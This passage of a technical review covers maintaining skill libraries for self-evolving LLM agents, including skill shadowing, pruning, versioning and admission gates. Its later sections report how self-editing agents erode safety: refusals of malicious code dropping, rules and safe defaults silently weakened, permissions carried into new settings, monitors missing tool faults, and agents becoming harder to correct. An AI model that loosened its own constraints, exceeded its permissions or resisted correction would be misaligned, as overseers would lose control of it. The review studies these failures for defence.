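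Much of the drop in accuracy came from similarity between skills. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right one every time. When the 20 skills were ten pairs with similar descriptions, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18–30%. With ten skills that each had two similar competitors, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o mini 37%.

Both models are old, and the skills were artificial. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, tested 15 newer models with 1,141 real skills. They also found a decline, but it was logarithmic, so each doubling of the library lowered the score by roughly the same number of points. Some errors came from "black-hole skills", whose descriptions are so general that models choose them for tasks meant for other skills.

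### Skill shadowing

In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) measured success on whole SkillsBench tasks to see whether choosing the wrong skill changes the result. They took 38 task-model combinations in which a skill raised the success rate by at least four points, then added other skills to the library. One task was to count coins in a Mario video. A skill for extracting video frames seemed to match the request better than the helpful skill did, and the agent opened the frame-extraction skill in all 26 attempts. Song and Wei call this skill shadowing.

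A larger library also makes the prompt longer, which could hurt the agent even when it chooses well. To separate the two effects, Song and Wei sorted attempts into three groups: those in which the agent opened only helpful skills, those in which it opened at least one other skill, and those in which it opened none. The total drop in success is then

*Δ = Σ π\*(ρ\* − ρ) + Σ (π\* − π)ρ*

where *π* is the share of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the success rate within it. The starred values are for the small library and the others for the large one. The first sum is the effect of the longer context, and the second is the effect of shadowing.

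Suppose the invoice agent has a small library. It opens the right skill in 90% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of those. In the other 10% it opens nothing and succeeds 40% of the time, for an overall success rate of 76%. With a large library, it opens the right skill in 60% of attempts, a wrong one in 20% and none in 20%, and its success rates in these cases are 75%, 30% and 40% respectively. The overall rate falls to 59%. Of the 17 points lost, 4.5 come from the longer context and 12.5 from shadowing.

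The table shows Song and Wei's results, in percentage points. Rounding explains why the first row doesn't add up.

| Skills in the library | Total drop | Shadowing | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 102 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| 202 | 21 | 14 | 7 |

Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main problem. But with 202 skills, the 95% interval for the context effect runs from −13 to +25 points, so context could matter just as much. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, adds that the 21-point drop isn't an estimate for a typical library, because the study included only tasks where the skills were known to help.

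Other studies found that agents more often open no skill at all. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the decline came as the library grew from one skill to ten, and growing it further to 30 changed little. In most failures with the larger libraries, the agent never opened a skill. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports the same pattern, and hiding the irrelevant skill descriptions largely fixed it. Xiaoxiao Li's experiment couldn't have detected this problem, because the models had to name a skill every time.

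Showing a model more skill descriptions can reduce its accuracy less than it reduces how often the model picks the right skill. *SkillBrowser* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on medical calculations. When the number of descriptions it saw rose from 4 to 32, the rate at which it loaded the right skill fell from 76.1% to 48.7%, but its accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 58.6%. The model could evidently do some of the calculations without the right skill.

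### Wrong skills that later ones build on

A faulty skill can enter the library because the admission gate measures the whole library's score, which varies by chance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, examined an agent that answers questions about long conversations. Its gate had accepted a new skill because the score rose by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then removed each skill in turn and ran the agent on the same 314 questions. The score rose by 0.005 without the new skill and fell by 0.084 without an older skill that inserts information into memory.

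This test was accurate only to about ±0.04, so the new skill might have helped or hurt slightly. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting an effect of 0.006 would take about

*314 × (0.04 / 0.006)² ≈ 14,000 questions*

Few developers would run that many for one skill, so a gate that accepts every small improvement will admit some useless or harmful skills.

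An agent can then carry the mistake into later skills. If the invoice agent has the rule that ignores differences under 20 euros, it may write a monthly-report skill that leaves them out and a supplier-rating skill that relies on the report. Deleting the original rule would not correct the other two. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses the term "skill technical debt" for such problems, meaning defects that may not break any single skill but interfere with later retrieval, combination or use.

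*SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether revising older versions of a skill library helps. On spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an agent that always revised its latest version scored 48.0%, while one that could also branch from earlier versions scored 71.5%. Part of the gain came from trying more revisions, since a method with extra attempts but no branching scored 64.4%. With Qwen3.8-Flash, branching raised the score only from 66.9% to 68.0%.

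### Skills that go out of date

A skill can also become wrong without any change to its text. The bank may change its export format, or a better model may no longer need the advice. For example, an instruction to copy every payment into a table before matching could help a weak model keep track, but with a stronger one it adds a step where copying errors can occur.

In the SKILLFORGE experiments, Ge and colleagues found that retired skills had peaked at an average success rate of 0.67, then lost 0.28 before they were retired. The most common reason was that their procedures were too rigid.

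How quickly a system detects that a skill has stopped working depends on how it calculates the skill's score. SKILLFORGE counts old and new uses equally, so a skill that succeeds in 80 of its first 100 uses must then fail 101 times in a row before its score falls below the retirement threshold of 0.4.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, instead give recent results more weight:

*u′ = 0.6u + 0.4r*

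where *u* is the old score and *r* is the average result on the latest tasks that used the skill. A skill with a score of 0.8 falls to 0.48 after one round of failures and 0.29 after two. This catches outdated skills sooner, but it also makes a good skill's score fall quickly after a few unlucky results. In tests with other weights, accuracy was 56.5% with a weight of 0.4 on new results, 52.4% with 0.1 and 53.1% with 0.8.

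### Instruction files that keep growing

Many coding agents read a file such as AGENTS.md at the start of every task. An agent that maintains its own file may add a rule after each failure, but nothing prompts it to remove old ones, because an unnecessary rule rarely causes an obvious error. After a year, the invoice agent could be reading advice about tax returns and former suppliers every time it matches a payment.

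Length alone may not be the main problem. Xiaoxiao Li also put each skill's full instructions in the prompt and varied their length from about 30 to 300 tokens. With 150 skills, the instructions totaled about 4,500 tokens at the shortest length and 45,000 at the longest, yet accuracy in choosing a skill hardly changed. But the instructions were generic, and the models only had to choose a skill, not carry it out.

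Unneeded or irrelevant rules do more harm because the agent may follow them. For example, the optimised skills that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent repeat its checks, with almost no gain in success.

In a guide to writing skills, Microsoft (2026) recommends running the agent without the skill first, then writing instructions only for what it gets wrong. The equivalent for an existing file is to remove a rule and see whether results get worse. This is safer than having a model shorten the whole file at once, which can cause context collapse.

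Another option is to move rules that apply only to some tasks into separate skills. Hu and colleagues compared SELM, which manages up to 30 skills, with SkillOpt, which improves a single document. On SkillsBench, with Claude Opus 4.6 and no agent harness, SELM solved 50.7% of tasks and SkillOpt solved 46.0%. The difference was smaller inside Claude Code, where SELM solved 60.9% and SkillOpt solved 58.3%. Splitting the file also means that the agent again has to choose the right skill.

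### Removing skills that don't help

SELM and SKILLFORGE both retire skills according to measured results. SELM also uses its score for retrieval. It first selects skills from the right category, then ranks them by

*R = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × u*

and gives the agent the top three. When a skill's score or its count of votes from the updating model gets too low, SELM moves it to a "graveyard" and blocks its name from being used again. The table shows what happened on spreadsheet tasks when Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system.

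| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.5% |
| Without the graveyard | 50.4% |
| Retrieval by relevance alone | 49.2% |
| Without the admission gate | 42.5% |

The same model scored 44.3% without any skills, so the library without a gate was no better than no library. In another run with a smaller model, doubling the library from five skills to ten left the score at 17.5%. The score rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two skills and voted against four. The graveyard blocks only a skill's name, so the same bad advice could return under a different one.

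SKILLFORGE's results suggest that retirement during training matters less. The table shows success rates on household tasks, online shopping and questions that require searching.

| Version | Household | Shopping | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4% | 78.4% | 48.7% |
| No retirement during training | 91.4% | 75.9% | 47.9% |
| No filtering before training | 90.7% | 74.9% | 47.5% |
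| No filtering, retirement or rewriting | 89.8% | 72.6% | 46.3% |

Without retirement, the household library grew to 132 skills instead of 100, but success fell by only one point. Ge and colleagues trained each version once, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

### Merging skills and narrowing the choice

Merging similar skills makes it easier for an agent to choose the right one, because fewer descriptions overlap. Xiaoxiao Li's results support this indirectly, since 20 distinct skills were much easier to choose from than ten similar pairs. But a merged skill can lose an exception that only one of the originals contained. If one supplier counts credit notes as negative invoices and another doesn't, a single "credit notes" skill has to keep both rules.

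A library can also keep all its skills and show the agent fewer at a time. Li tested a hierarchy in which the model first chose a group and then one of three similar skills within it. In libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The practical benefit is probably smaller. Some groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum" and "Compute Total", so some choices counted as errors might still have led to the right answer. The groups also matched the tasks neatly, and groups in real libraries may not.

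Choosing a few skills before the task starts risks leaving out one the agent needs later. *Lost in Implicit Routing* still found this selection more effective than having the agent plan its skill use with every description visible. The paper suggests repeating the selection during the task.

Some systems also record how skills depend on one another. According to Yubo Li's survey, SkillOps gives each skill a typed contract and checks the library as a graph. Such a record would be useful before deleting a skill, because the deletion can make another skill look useless. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the memory-insertion skill's contribution fell from 0.084 to 0.018 when they removed a skill for capturing relationships.

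Expiry dates are simpler and need no test results. They suit information that is known to change, such as the tax rate for a particular year. They work poorly for most other skills, which go out of date when the model or a file format changes, not after a fixed time. Instead of expiring the skill, the date could trigger a new test of it.

### How pruning can remove a vital skill

Suppose the invoice agent has a skill for recognising fraud when a supplier's bank details change, and it needs this skill once in every 1,000 invoices. The chance that it never uses the skill in 500 invoices is

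*0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 61%*

A rule that deletes unused skills would therefore probably delete this one. But if the skill prevents a loss of 20,000 euros each time it is used, it saves an average of 20 euros per invoice, far more than it costs to keep a short description in the prompt.

SKILLFORGE partly avoids this mistake by retiring a low-scoring skill only after it has been used a minimum number of times. But a useless new skill can stay in the library indefinitely if the agent rarely retrieves it.

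Success rates can also be misleading when a skill is for difficult tasks. Suppose an agent resolves 5% of supplier disputes without a skill and 35% with one. With its threshold of 0.4, SKILLFORGE would retire that skill but keep one for easy invoices that the agent gets right 95% of the time with or without help. Comparing results with and without each skill would avoid this. Ge and colleagues report that such a comparison agreed with 93% of their retirement decisions, so their simpler score was usually good enough in those experiments. The score is least reliable for rare, difficult tasks, where wrongly deleting a skill does the most harm.

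### When maintenance isn't worth the cost

Maintenance has little to offer a small library of clearly different skills, or an agent that will do only a few more tasks. Suppose a round of testing and pruning takes 200 attempts and raises the success rate by two points. If each failure costs one extra attempt, the round pays for itself after

*200 / 0.02 = 10,000 tasks*

If each failure costs as much as 100 attempts, it breaks even after 100 tasks. An agent that reconciles a small company's invoices once a month might never reach the first figure, but it could reach 100 within a few months if each invoice counts as a task.

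## Do safety constraints survive when an agent changes itself?

An agent can get better at its tasks while becoming less likely to follow its safety rules. A gate that measures only task success will accept the changes that cause this, and pruning skills by success rate won't remove them.

### How a useful change can weaken a rule

Suppose the accountant asks the invoice agent for a payment summary with full bank details so that she can check them. The request is harmless, but after she approves the result, the agent saves the rule "always include full bank details in payment summaries" and applies it to every recipient. A month later, a supplier asks what it is owed, and the agent sends a summary that includes the company's account numbers.

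A note can also lose its conditions when the agent shortens it. "The accountant approved this supplier's June payment" might become "the accountant approves this supplier's payments". *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes EAL-Bench, a benchmark for this problem that is used to test how false memories of authorisation can lead agents to act without permission.

Inside a tool, a safe default can become optional. Suppose the agent changes the first line of its reporting script from the first version below to the second:

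```python
def payment_report(payments, hide_accounts=True):
def payment_report(payments, hide_accounts=False):
```

The script now hides account numbers only when the agent requests it. Both versions would pass a test that checks the totals.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), concludes that legitimate information can become unsafe when an agent keeps it longer, applies it more widely or gives it more authority than its original context justified. A procedure's success shows that it was useful, but doesn't give the agent permission to use it elsewhere.

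### Misevolution in four parts of an agent

Shao and colleagues looked for misevolution in each of the four parts of an agent that can change. To test the model, they compared four versions of Qwen2.5 before and after Absolute Zero, a training method in which a model generates its own coding problems and learns from solving them. All four became less safe. One specialised for code refused 31.3% of requests for malicious programs before this training and 0.6% afterwards. The researchers found nothing harmful in the problems it had trained on. They suspect that safety training is so shallow that training towards another goal can erode it.

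The memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software tasks. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. Afterwards, with its saved strategies in the prompt and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the drop in refusals, or whether any long text about programming would have had a similar effect.

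In another memory experiment, researchers wrote histories in which a bad shortcut, such as refunding customers who hadn't asked for a refund, had earned good ratings. Several leading models given these histories chose the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but none chose it without them. Behaviour can also change suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved consistently until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and its safety had collapsed by round 60.

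Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for a harmless first task, then reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of these cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The results include no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it's unclear how much of the risk came from reuse.

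The workflow test used AFlow on short programming problems. The best workflow it found wrote three answers and selected one. It contained nothing that looked unsafe, yet refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Simple arithmetic can explain most of this. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the workflow prefers any answer to a refusal, it refuses only when all three attempts do:

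*0.363³ = 4.8%*

Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an ordinary selection step can undo a model's caution.

The table shows one result for each part, along with the effect of the fix that the researchers tried.

| Part | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
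| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Unsafe outcomes when reusing a tool | Not measured | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The researchers gave the model extra safety training on 1,000 examples. For memory, they added a sentence telling the agent to treat past experience as reference material and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers. For tools, they recommended scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse.

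None of the fixes restored the original level of safety. The drop in safety was not visible in task performance, because SE-Agent's success rate on the software tasks had risen from 46% to 60%. The fixes also relied on people to notice the problem. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether an agent can stay safe through repeated changes without human input.

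### SEABench

Openly harmful requests test only part of an agent's safety. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September, tests whether lessons from ordinary office and household work cause harm in later tasks. The agent works for a fictional person and can access 89 files, including email, calendars, bank records and health information.

The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks, the agent can edit one part of its scaffold: its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. It receives feedback on whether it completed each task but none on safety. Editing then stops, and the agent attempts five safety tests, all of which it could complete without causing harm. A paired agent, which uses the same model but has never edited itself, attempts the same tests.

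The sequences cover four kinds of failure:

- revealing private information that the recipient doesn't need
- carrying information or permissions into a setting where they don't apply
- presenting guesses as facts
- skipping a required confirmation or authorisation

Das and colleagues ran the benchmark with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, for a total of 720 safety tests. Agents that had edited themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the paired agents. But they failed 316 of the safety tests (43.9%), while the paired agents failed none.

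The 43.9% and the zero both depend on how the safety tests were selected, so they aren't base rates. A program started from tests that the unedited agent had already handled safely, then revised each task up to five times, looking for versions on which the self-edited agent failed and the paired agent didn't.

Counting every version of the tests that the program tried gives a smaller difference. Self-edited agents failed on 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and paired agents failed on 833 (24.3%). Both agents failed on 591 versions, only the self-edited agent on 514, and only the paired agent on 242. Self-editing therefore made failures more common, but more than half of the self-edited agents' failures also occurred without it. This count also comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't measure how often they would happen in normal use.

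In one case, an agent running on Grok 4.3 had learned to put complete membership numbers on insurance paperwork and saved this as a permanent rule for all such administrative work. Later, the user asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and it included her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance in the message. The user had asked for these details, so the saved rule wasn't the only cause of the mistake, but the paired agent handled the same request safely.

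### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before it acts. The monitor combines a trained classifier with a language model that checks whether a suspected risk is still part of the agent's plan. On reasoning from Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 failures (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe attempts (9.7%). The table compares the failure rate across all three models with the monitor's success on Kimi K2.5.

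| Part the agent could edit | Tests with a safety failure | Failures caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 37.1% | 88.9% |

The monitor worked worst where failures were most common. An agent that follows a bad rule often mentions the rule while planning, but an agent that calls a faulty tool may have no reason to think about its code. One agent in the study had written a tool that removed sensitive information only on request, much like the reporting script above. Catching that kind of fault requires checking the tool's code or output.

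The monitor also needs the full text of the reasoning. The researchers couldn't use it with Grok 4.3, which encrypts its reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna provides only short summaries. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where failures are presumably rarer. If one attempt in 100 were unsafe and the monitor's accuracy stayed the same, only about 7% of its warnings would be correct.

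### Unsafe skills in later tasks

Harm is more likely to persist if an agent's past work includes unsafe tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe*, published in August 2026, calls this skill misevolution. The agent saves an unsafe procedure in a skill, retrieves the skill for a later harmless task, and causes harm by following it.

The experiments used 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence had nine harmful tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three more harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over to the new session, so any harm carried over from the earlier tasks had to come from the library. The experiments covered 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all with the same language model.

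All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm. Skill learning helped with harmless work during the earlier tasks in 15 combinations, but it also made agents more likely to complete the harmful tasks in 17. Someone who chose a method by its success rate would miss the added risk.

These figures depend on the planted tasks. Across the combinations, agents caused harm in an average of 13.1% of new-session tasks. When the researchers replaced the harmful planted tasks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%. In this experiment, a skill library built only from ordinary work was therefore much safer, although Das and colleagues found that ordinary work can also produce unsafe rules.

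The paper's defence, SAFEEVOLVE, checks skills twice. When the agent writes a skill, one model rates its risk and marks unsafe passages, and another deletes or narrows them without adding anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, SAFEEVOLVE ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk. It retires a skill once enough evidence of harm accumulates.

The researchers tested this on one agent with two skill-learning methods. The table shows average results for the new session.

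| Version | Tasks with harm | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, using only evidence of usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SAFEEVOLVE | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SAFEEVOLVE-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SAFEEVOLVE prevented the most harm, but it reduced how much useful work the agent completed. SAFEEVOLVE-UP largely avoided this loss by testing each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it.

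The second row suggests that much of the benefit came from better maintenance in general. Managing skills only for usefulness reduced harm by 13.3 points, compared with 17.3 for SAFEEVOLVE, and the agent completed far more work. The difference is only six tasks out of 150, so it needs a larger test.

### Should an agent be able to edit its constraints?

Many agents keep their safety rules in the same kind of text as their other instructions. A model that shortens this text, a step called compaction, can drop a rule by accident, and *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how this can happen silently. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested the effect in four areas chosen because violations were likely. Agents never violated the constraints when the shortened text kept them, but did so 87% of the time when it left them out.

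Testing an edit doesn't always reveal that it has weakened a rule. Suppose the invoice agent has instructions to confirm changed bank details by phone and to ask the accountant before paying a changed account. If an edit weakens the first instruction, the second can still prevent fraud, so the test score stays the same. A later edit can then weaken the second instruction too.

In one experiment in *Masked Erosion* (2026), an agent's edits had changed a rule about credentials so that the check ran only when the agent was already suspicious. With no other safeguard in place, the agent misused credentials in 63% of runs, compared with 38% under the original rule. Two stronger models caused no harm in tests of the complete edited agents, so the danger depends partly on the model. A language model asked to spot weakened rules was a poor safeguard. It flagged 17 of 45 rewrites, only two of which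 had loosened the rule, and it did not flag the change that had led to harm in another test.

Small losses could also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each generation of an agent is 1% less likely to follow its safety rules, the total loss after 50 generations is

*1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%*

This assumes that every generation gets worse and nothing reverses the damage. But an ordinary test would rarely detect a 1% change, so a gate that compares each version only with the previous one could miss the trend. Comparing each version with the original would reveal it sooner.

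It is safer to put the most important limits in software the agent can't change. For example, the company's payment service could reject any transfer above 5,000 euros without the accountant's approval, whatever is in the agent's notes. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) found that written prohibitions prevented only some unwanted changes to an agent's settings, while an enforced check blocked every change it covered.

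Several designs follow this principle. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness, so its system keeps them outside the part the agent can edit. *Ouroboros* (2026) lets a coding agent revise its own core, but people can still stop it or restore an earlier version. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that a new ability shouldn't bring new permissions. If the invoice agent writes a tool for sending payments, it should still need a person's approval to use it. The protected part should also include the records that checks rely on, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers.

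Limits enforced by a program can't entirely replace written rules. A program can check a payment against a limit, but deciding whether a friend needs to know about a medical appointment requires judgement. The written rules may also need to change as the agent meets new situations.

Some systems therefore let a model improve the safety text. *SafeEvolve* (2026), which is unrelated to SAFEEVOLVE, has a model revise the safety prompt after failures and tells it to keep edits small and avoid refusing legitimate requests. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) allows changes to safety instructions, memories and skills between tasks, but not to the tools, the evaluator or the code that runs the agent. This is a reasonable compromise if the limits that prevent serious harm are outside the editable text.

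Stricter gates also reject useful changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of updates that made an agent worse from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of improvements missed from zero to 16.5%. Those updates affected performance, not safety in particular. The selection test agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, so the gate had become stricter without becoming much better at telling good updates from bad ones.

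### Can self-modification make later correction harder?

An agent could follow every current rule and still become harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent must keep the ability to learn from future corrections, which they call teachability. One of their examples is a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections. In simplified form, each update is

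*change = a × task signal + b × correction signal*

If the agent edits itself so that *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the same correction has a tenth of its former effect. The agent may still do its usual tasks well, so ordinary tests won't reveal the loss.

The argument assumes that the agent can change what it can represent, how it learns or which edits it accepts, that it favours edits that increase its measured utility, and that corrections sometimes conflict with that utility. An agent with fixed weights and a fixed gate has fewer ways to become unteachable, but it could still save a rule with a similar effect, such as one that gives its own successful notes priority over the accountant's comments.

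An earlier theoretical paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), shows that an agent that maximises its immediate reward at every step has an incentive to modify itself, while one that predicts the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current goals does not. These results assume that the agent knows what its changes will do. They also cover only what the agent would choose. A gate that rewards only task success can still select harmful edits when the agent has no incentive to modify itself.

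The experimental evidence for declining teachability is weak. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier either up to a set limit or well beyond it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the same correction improved the overtrained classifier by 0.44 percentage points and the other by 0.50. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The classifier also didn't modify itself, so the experiment tests only one possible mechanism.

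Wang and colleagues propose accepting a self-edit only if it maintains both the agent's performance and its teachability, with this check outside the agent's control. They respond to the objection that hard limits on an agent's actions are safer than relying on its ability to learn. They agree that such limits are necessary, but point out that they don't help an agent adopt a new rule when the law or its job changes.

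Developers could test this by giving the old and new versions of an agent the same corrections. For the invoice agent, they might use the accountant's comments on ten credit notes, then compare how much each version improves on credit notes it hasn't seen. If the new version improves much less, its self-edits may have made it harder to correct, even if it now matches more invoices.

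## How are skills and self-edits reviewed, versioned and rolled back?

Software teams have long guarded against changes that look good but cause trouble later by recording where each change came from, testing it, having somebody read it, releasing it gradually and keeping the previous version. Changes that an agent makes to itself can go through the same steps, although the agent's behaviour varies from run to run and its changes arrive faster.

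### One change to the invoice agent

Suppose a Swiss supplier invoices the company in francs and collects its money by direct debit. The conversion into euros leaves small differences that the agent's matching function can't explain. After three such payments, the agent proposes changing one line of the function:

```diff
- if sum(unpaid[i] for i in ids) == amount
+ if abs(sum(unpaid[i] for i in ids) - amount) <= 0.01 * amount
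```

The function would now accept any payment within 1% of the invoiced total.

The proposal comes with a record of the payments that prompted it, the model that wrote it and the version it would replace. Here the record shows that all the evidence comes from one supplier. It would also show if a rule had come from a supplier's email rather than from the accountant.

Tests then replay earlier months and find that the new function assigns a payment of 1,000 euros to an invoice for 1,005 euros, because it reaches that invoice before the exact match. Somebody also has to compare the two versions of the code, because tests can't catch a problem that never arose in those months. A reviewer can see that the new line applies to every supplier, although only one needed it. The agent revises the change so that the function looks for exact matches first and allows the 1% tolerance only for suppliers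 who bill in francs.

The accountant then tries the new version on the Swiss supplier's payments for a month. This limited release can reveal problems with live data, such as a new bank fee, but it easily misses rare ones. A fault that affects one payment in 200 has only a 22% chance of appearing among 50 payments.

After the full release, she tracks how often she has to correct the agent. Three months later, she notices that the differences are always in the supplier's favour. The supplier has been collecting 0.8% more than it invoices, and the tolerance has hidden this. She restores the previous version.

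### How much do admission gates help?

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) reports one of the largest effects of checking skills. The system writes a skill for a single SkillsBench task, and a separate session of the same model, called the verifier, writes tests for the output. If a test fails, the verifier explains why, and the system revises the skill. If all the tests pass, the system runs the benchmark's hidden tests, which return only pass or fail. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 71.1% with the verifier and 41.1% without it.

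However, both versions used the hidden tests for the final decision, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of an admission gate. Without the verifier, the system lost the explanations of failures and up to 15 chances to repair the skill before the hidden tests. It then did no better than an agent that only read the background documents, which scored 42.4%. Each reduced version ran only once, but a 30-point difference on 85 tasks is too large to attribute to chance. A bigger limitation is that the system developed and tested each skill on the same task, with up to five tries at the hidden tests, so the results don't show that the skills work on new tasks.

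*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a website, writes functions for common actions, then tests and debugs them. While practising on a medical website, for example, the agent found that several buttons matched its instruction to click "Search", so it made the instruction more specific. With the finished functions, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The paper doesn't compare tested functions with untested ones, so how much of the gain came from testing is unknown.

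Other papers did remove a checking step. *Skill-V* (2026) reports a success rate of 95.3% with validation enforced and 75.0% without it. In *VeriSkill* (2026), which develops skills for proving programs correct, removing the loop that revises and retests lessons cut the pass rate from 57.3% to 36.0%. Like the verifier in CoEvoSkills, that loop improves lessons as well as checking them. In *SkillAlchemy* (2026), removing the admission step lowered scores in all three areas tested, and in office work it lowered them more than removing any other part did.

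A gate can also prevent regressions, which are failures on tasks the agent used to complete. *SkillGen* (2026) reports that early versions of a skill can fix some failures while causing others. *SKILL.nb* (2026) reports more regressions without its gates, but the result comes from a single run and the paper treats it as diagnostic only.

### AgentDevel: self-improvement as software release

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, gives the clearest test of a gate by itself. AgentDevel keeps one official version of an agent and improves it in a cycle:

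1. It runs the agent on a set of training tasks and records the trajectories and results.
2. A critic model describes what went wrong in each failure, such as a missing step. It can't see the agent's prompt or code.
3. A script, which a model writes anew in each cycle, counts the kinds of failure and picks out examples.
4. The system writes one new version, called a release candidate, with a statement of which failures it should fix.
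5. It runs the candidate on the same tasks and lists every task that changed from failure to success or from success to failure. It then either promotes the candidate or discards it.

In the third cycle on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28. AgentDevel rejected it, though a gate based only on average score would have accepted it.

The table shows the WebArena results when Zhang removed or changed parts of the system. The regressions are on training tasks, and a "bad release" is an accepted version with more regressions than a preset limit.

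| Version | Success on held-out tasks | Regressions | Bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 34.2% | 18 (3.1%) | 0 |
| Without the gate | 35.0% | 95 (14.8%) | 4 |
| Without the diagnostic scripts | 31.8% | 22 (3.9%) | 0 |
| Critic can see the agent's code | 32.5% | 40 (6.7%) | 0 |

The gate prevented most regressions but didn't raise the success rate on held-out tasks. The system scored 0.8 points higher without the gate, but this is probably noise, since the paper's main results give 35.5% for the full system. A gate like this helps someone who relies on what the agent can already do, such as an accountant who no longer double-checks simple invoices.

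That benefit may be smaller on new work, because the gate tested candidates on the same tasks that had prompted the changes. The full system succeeded on 78.5% of those tasks, more than twice its rate on held-out ones. The agents also started out weak. On SWE-bench Verified, AgentDevel raised the success rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 15% to 30%, less than half the rate of the simple agent that Live-SWE-agent builds on, using the same model.

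### Is the gain real?

Suppose the invoice agent succeeds on 70 of 100 test tasks and a candidate succeeds on 73. The standard error of the first score is

*√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points*

The second score is about as uncertain, so if the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.6 = 6.5 points. A three-point gain is less than half of that. Each version would need almost 1,900 attempts for a gain of that size to be twice the standard error.

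If both versions attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task gives more information than the net change in score. A net gain of three could mean three fixes and no regressions, or 15 fixes and 12 regressions. If fixes and regressions were equally likely, a net gain of at least three would occur 12.5% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second. Neither result is strong evidence of improvement, and in the second case the new version also fails 12 tasks that the old one passed.

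*SkillCycle* (2026) compared an agent's results with and without each of ten proposed edits to its skills. To pass, an edit needed a net gain overall and no net loss in any affected type of task. Two edits passed, with net gains of only two and four successes over three sets of runs, so luck may have helped them. One rejected edit produced three successes and six failures.

Rejecting every candidate that breaks a task would be too strict, because an unchanged agent also fails now and then. If it succeeds 97% of the time on each of 100 tasks, the chance that a second run breaks nothing that worked in the first is

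*(1 − 0.97 × 0.03)¹⁰⁰ = 5%*

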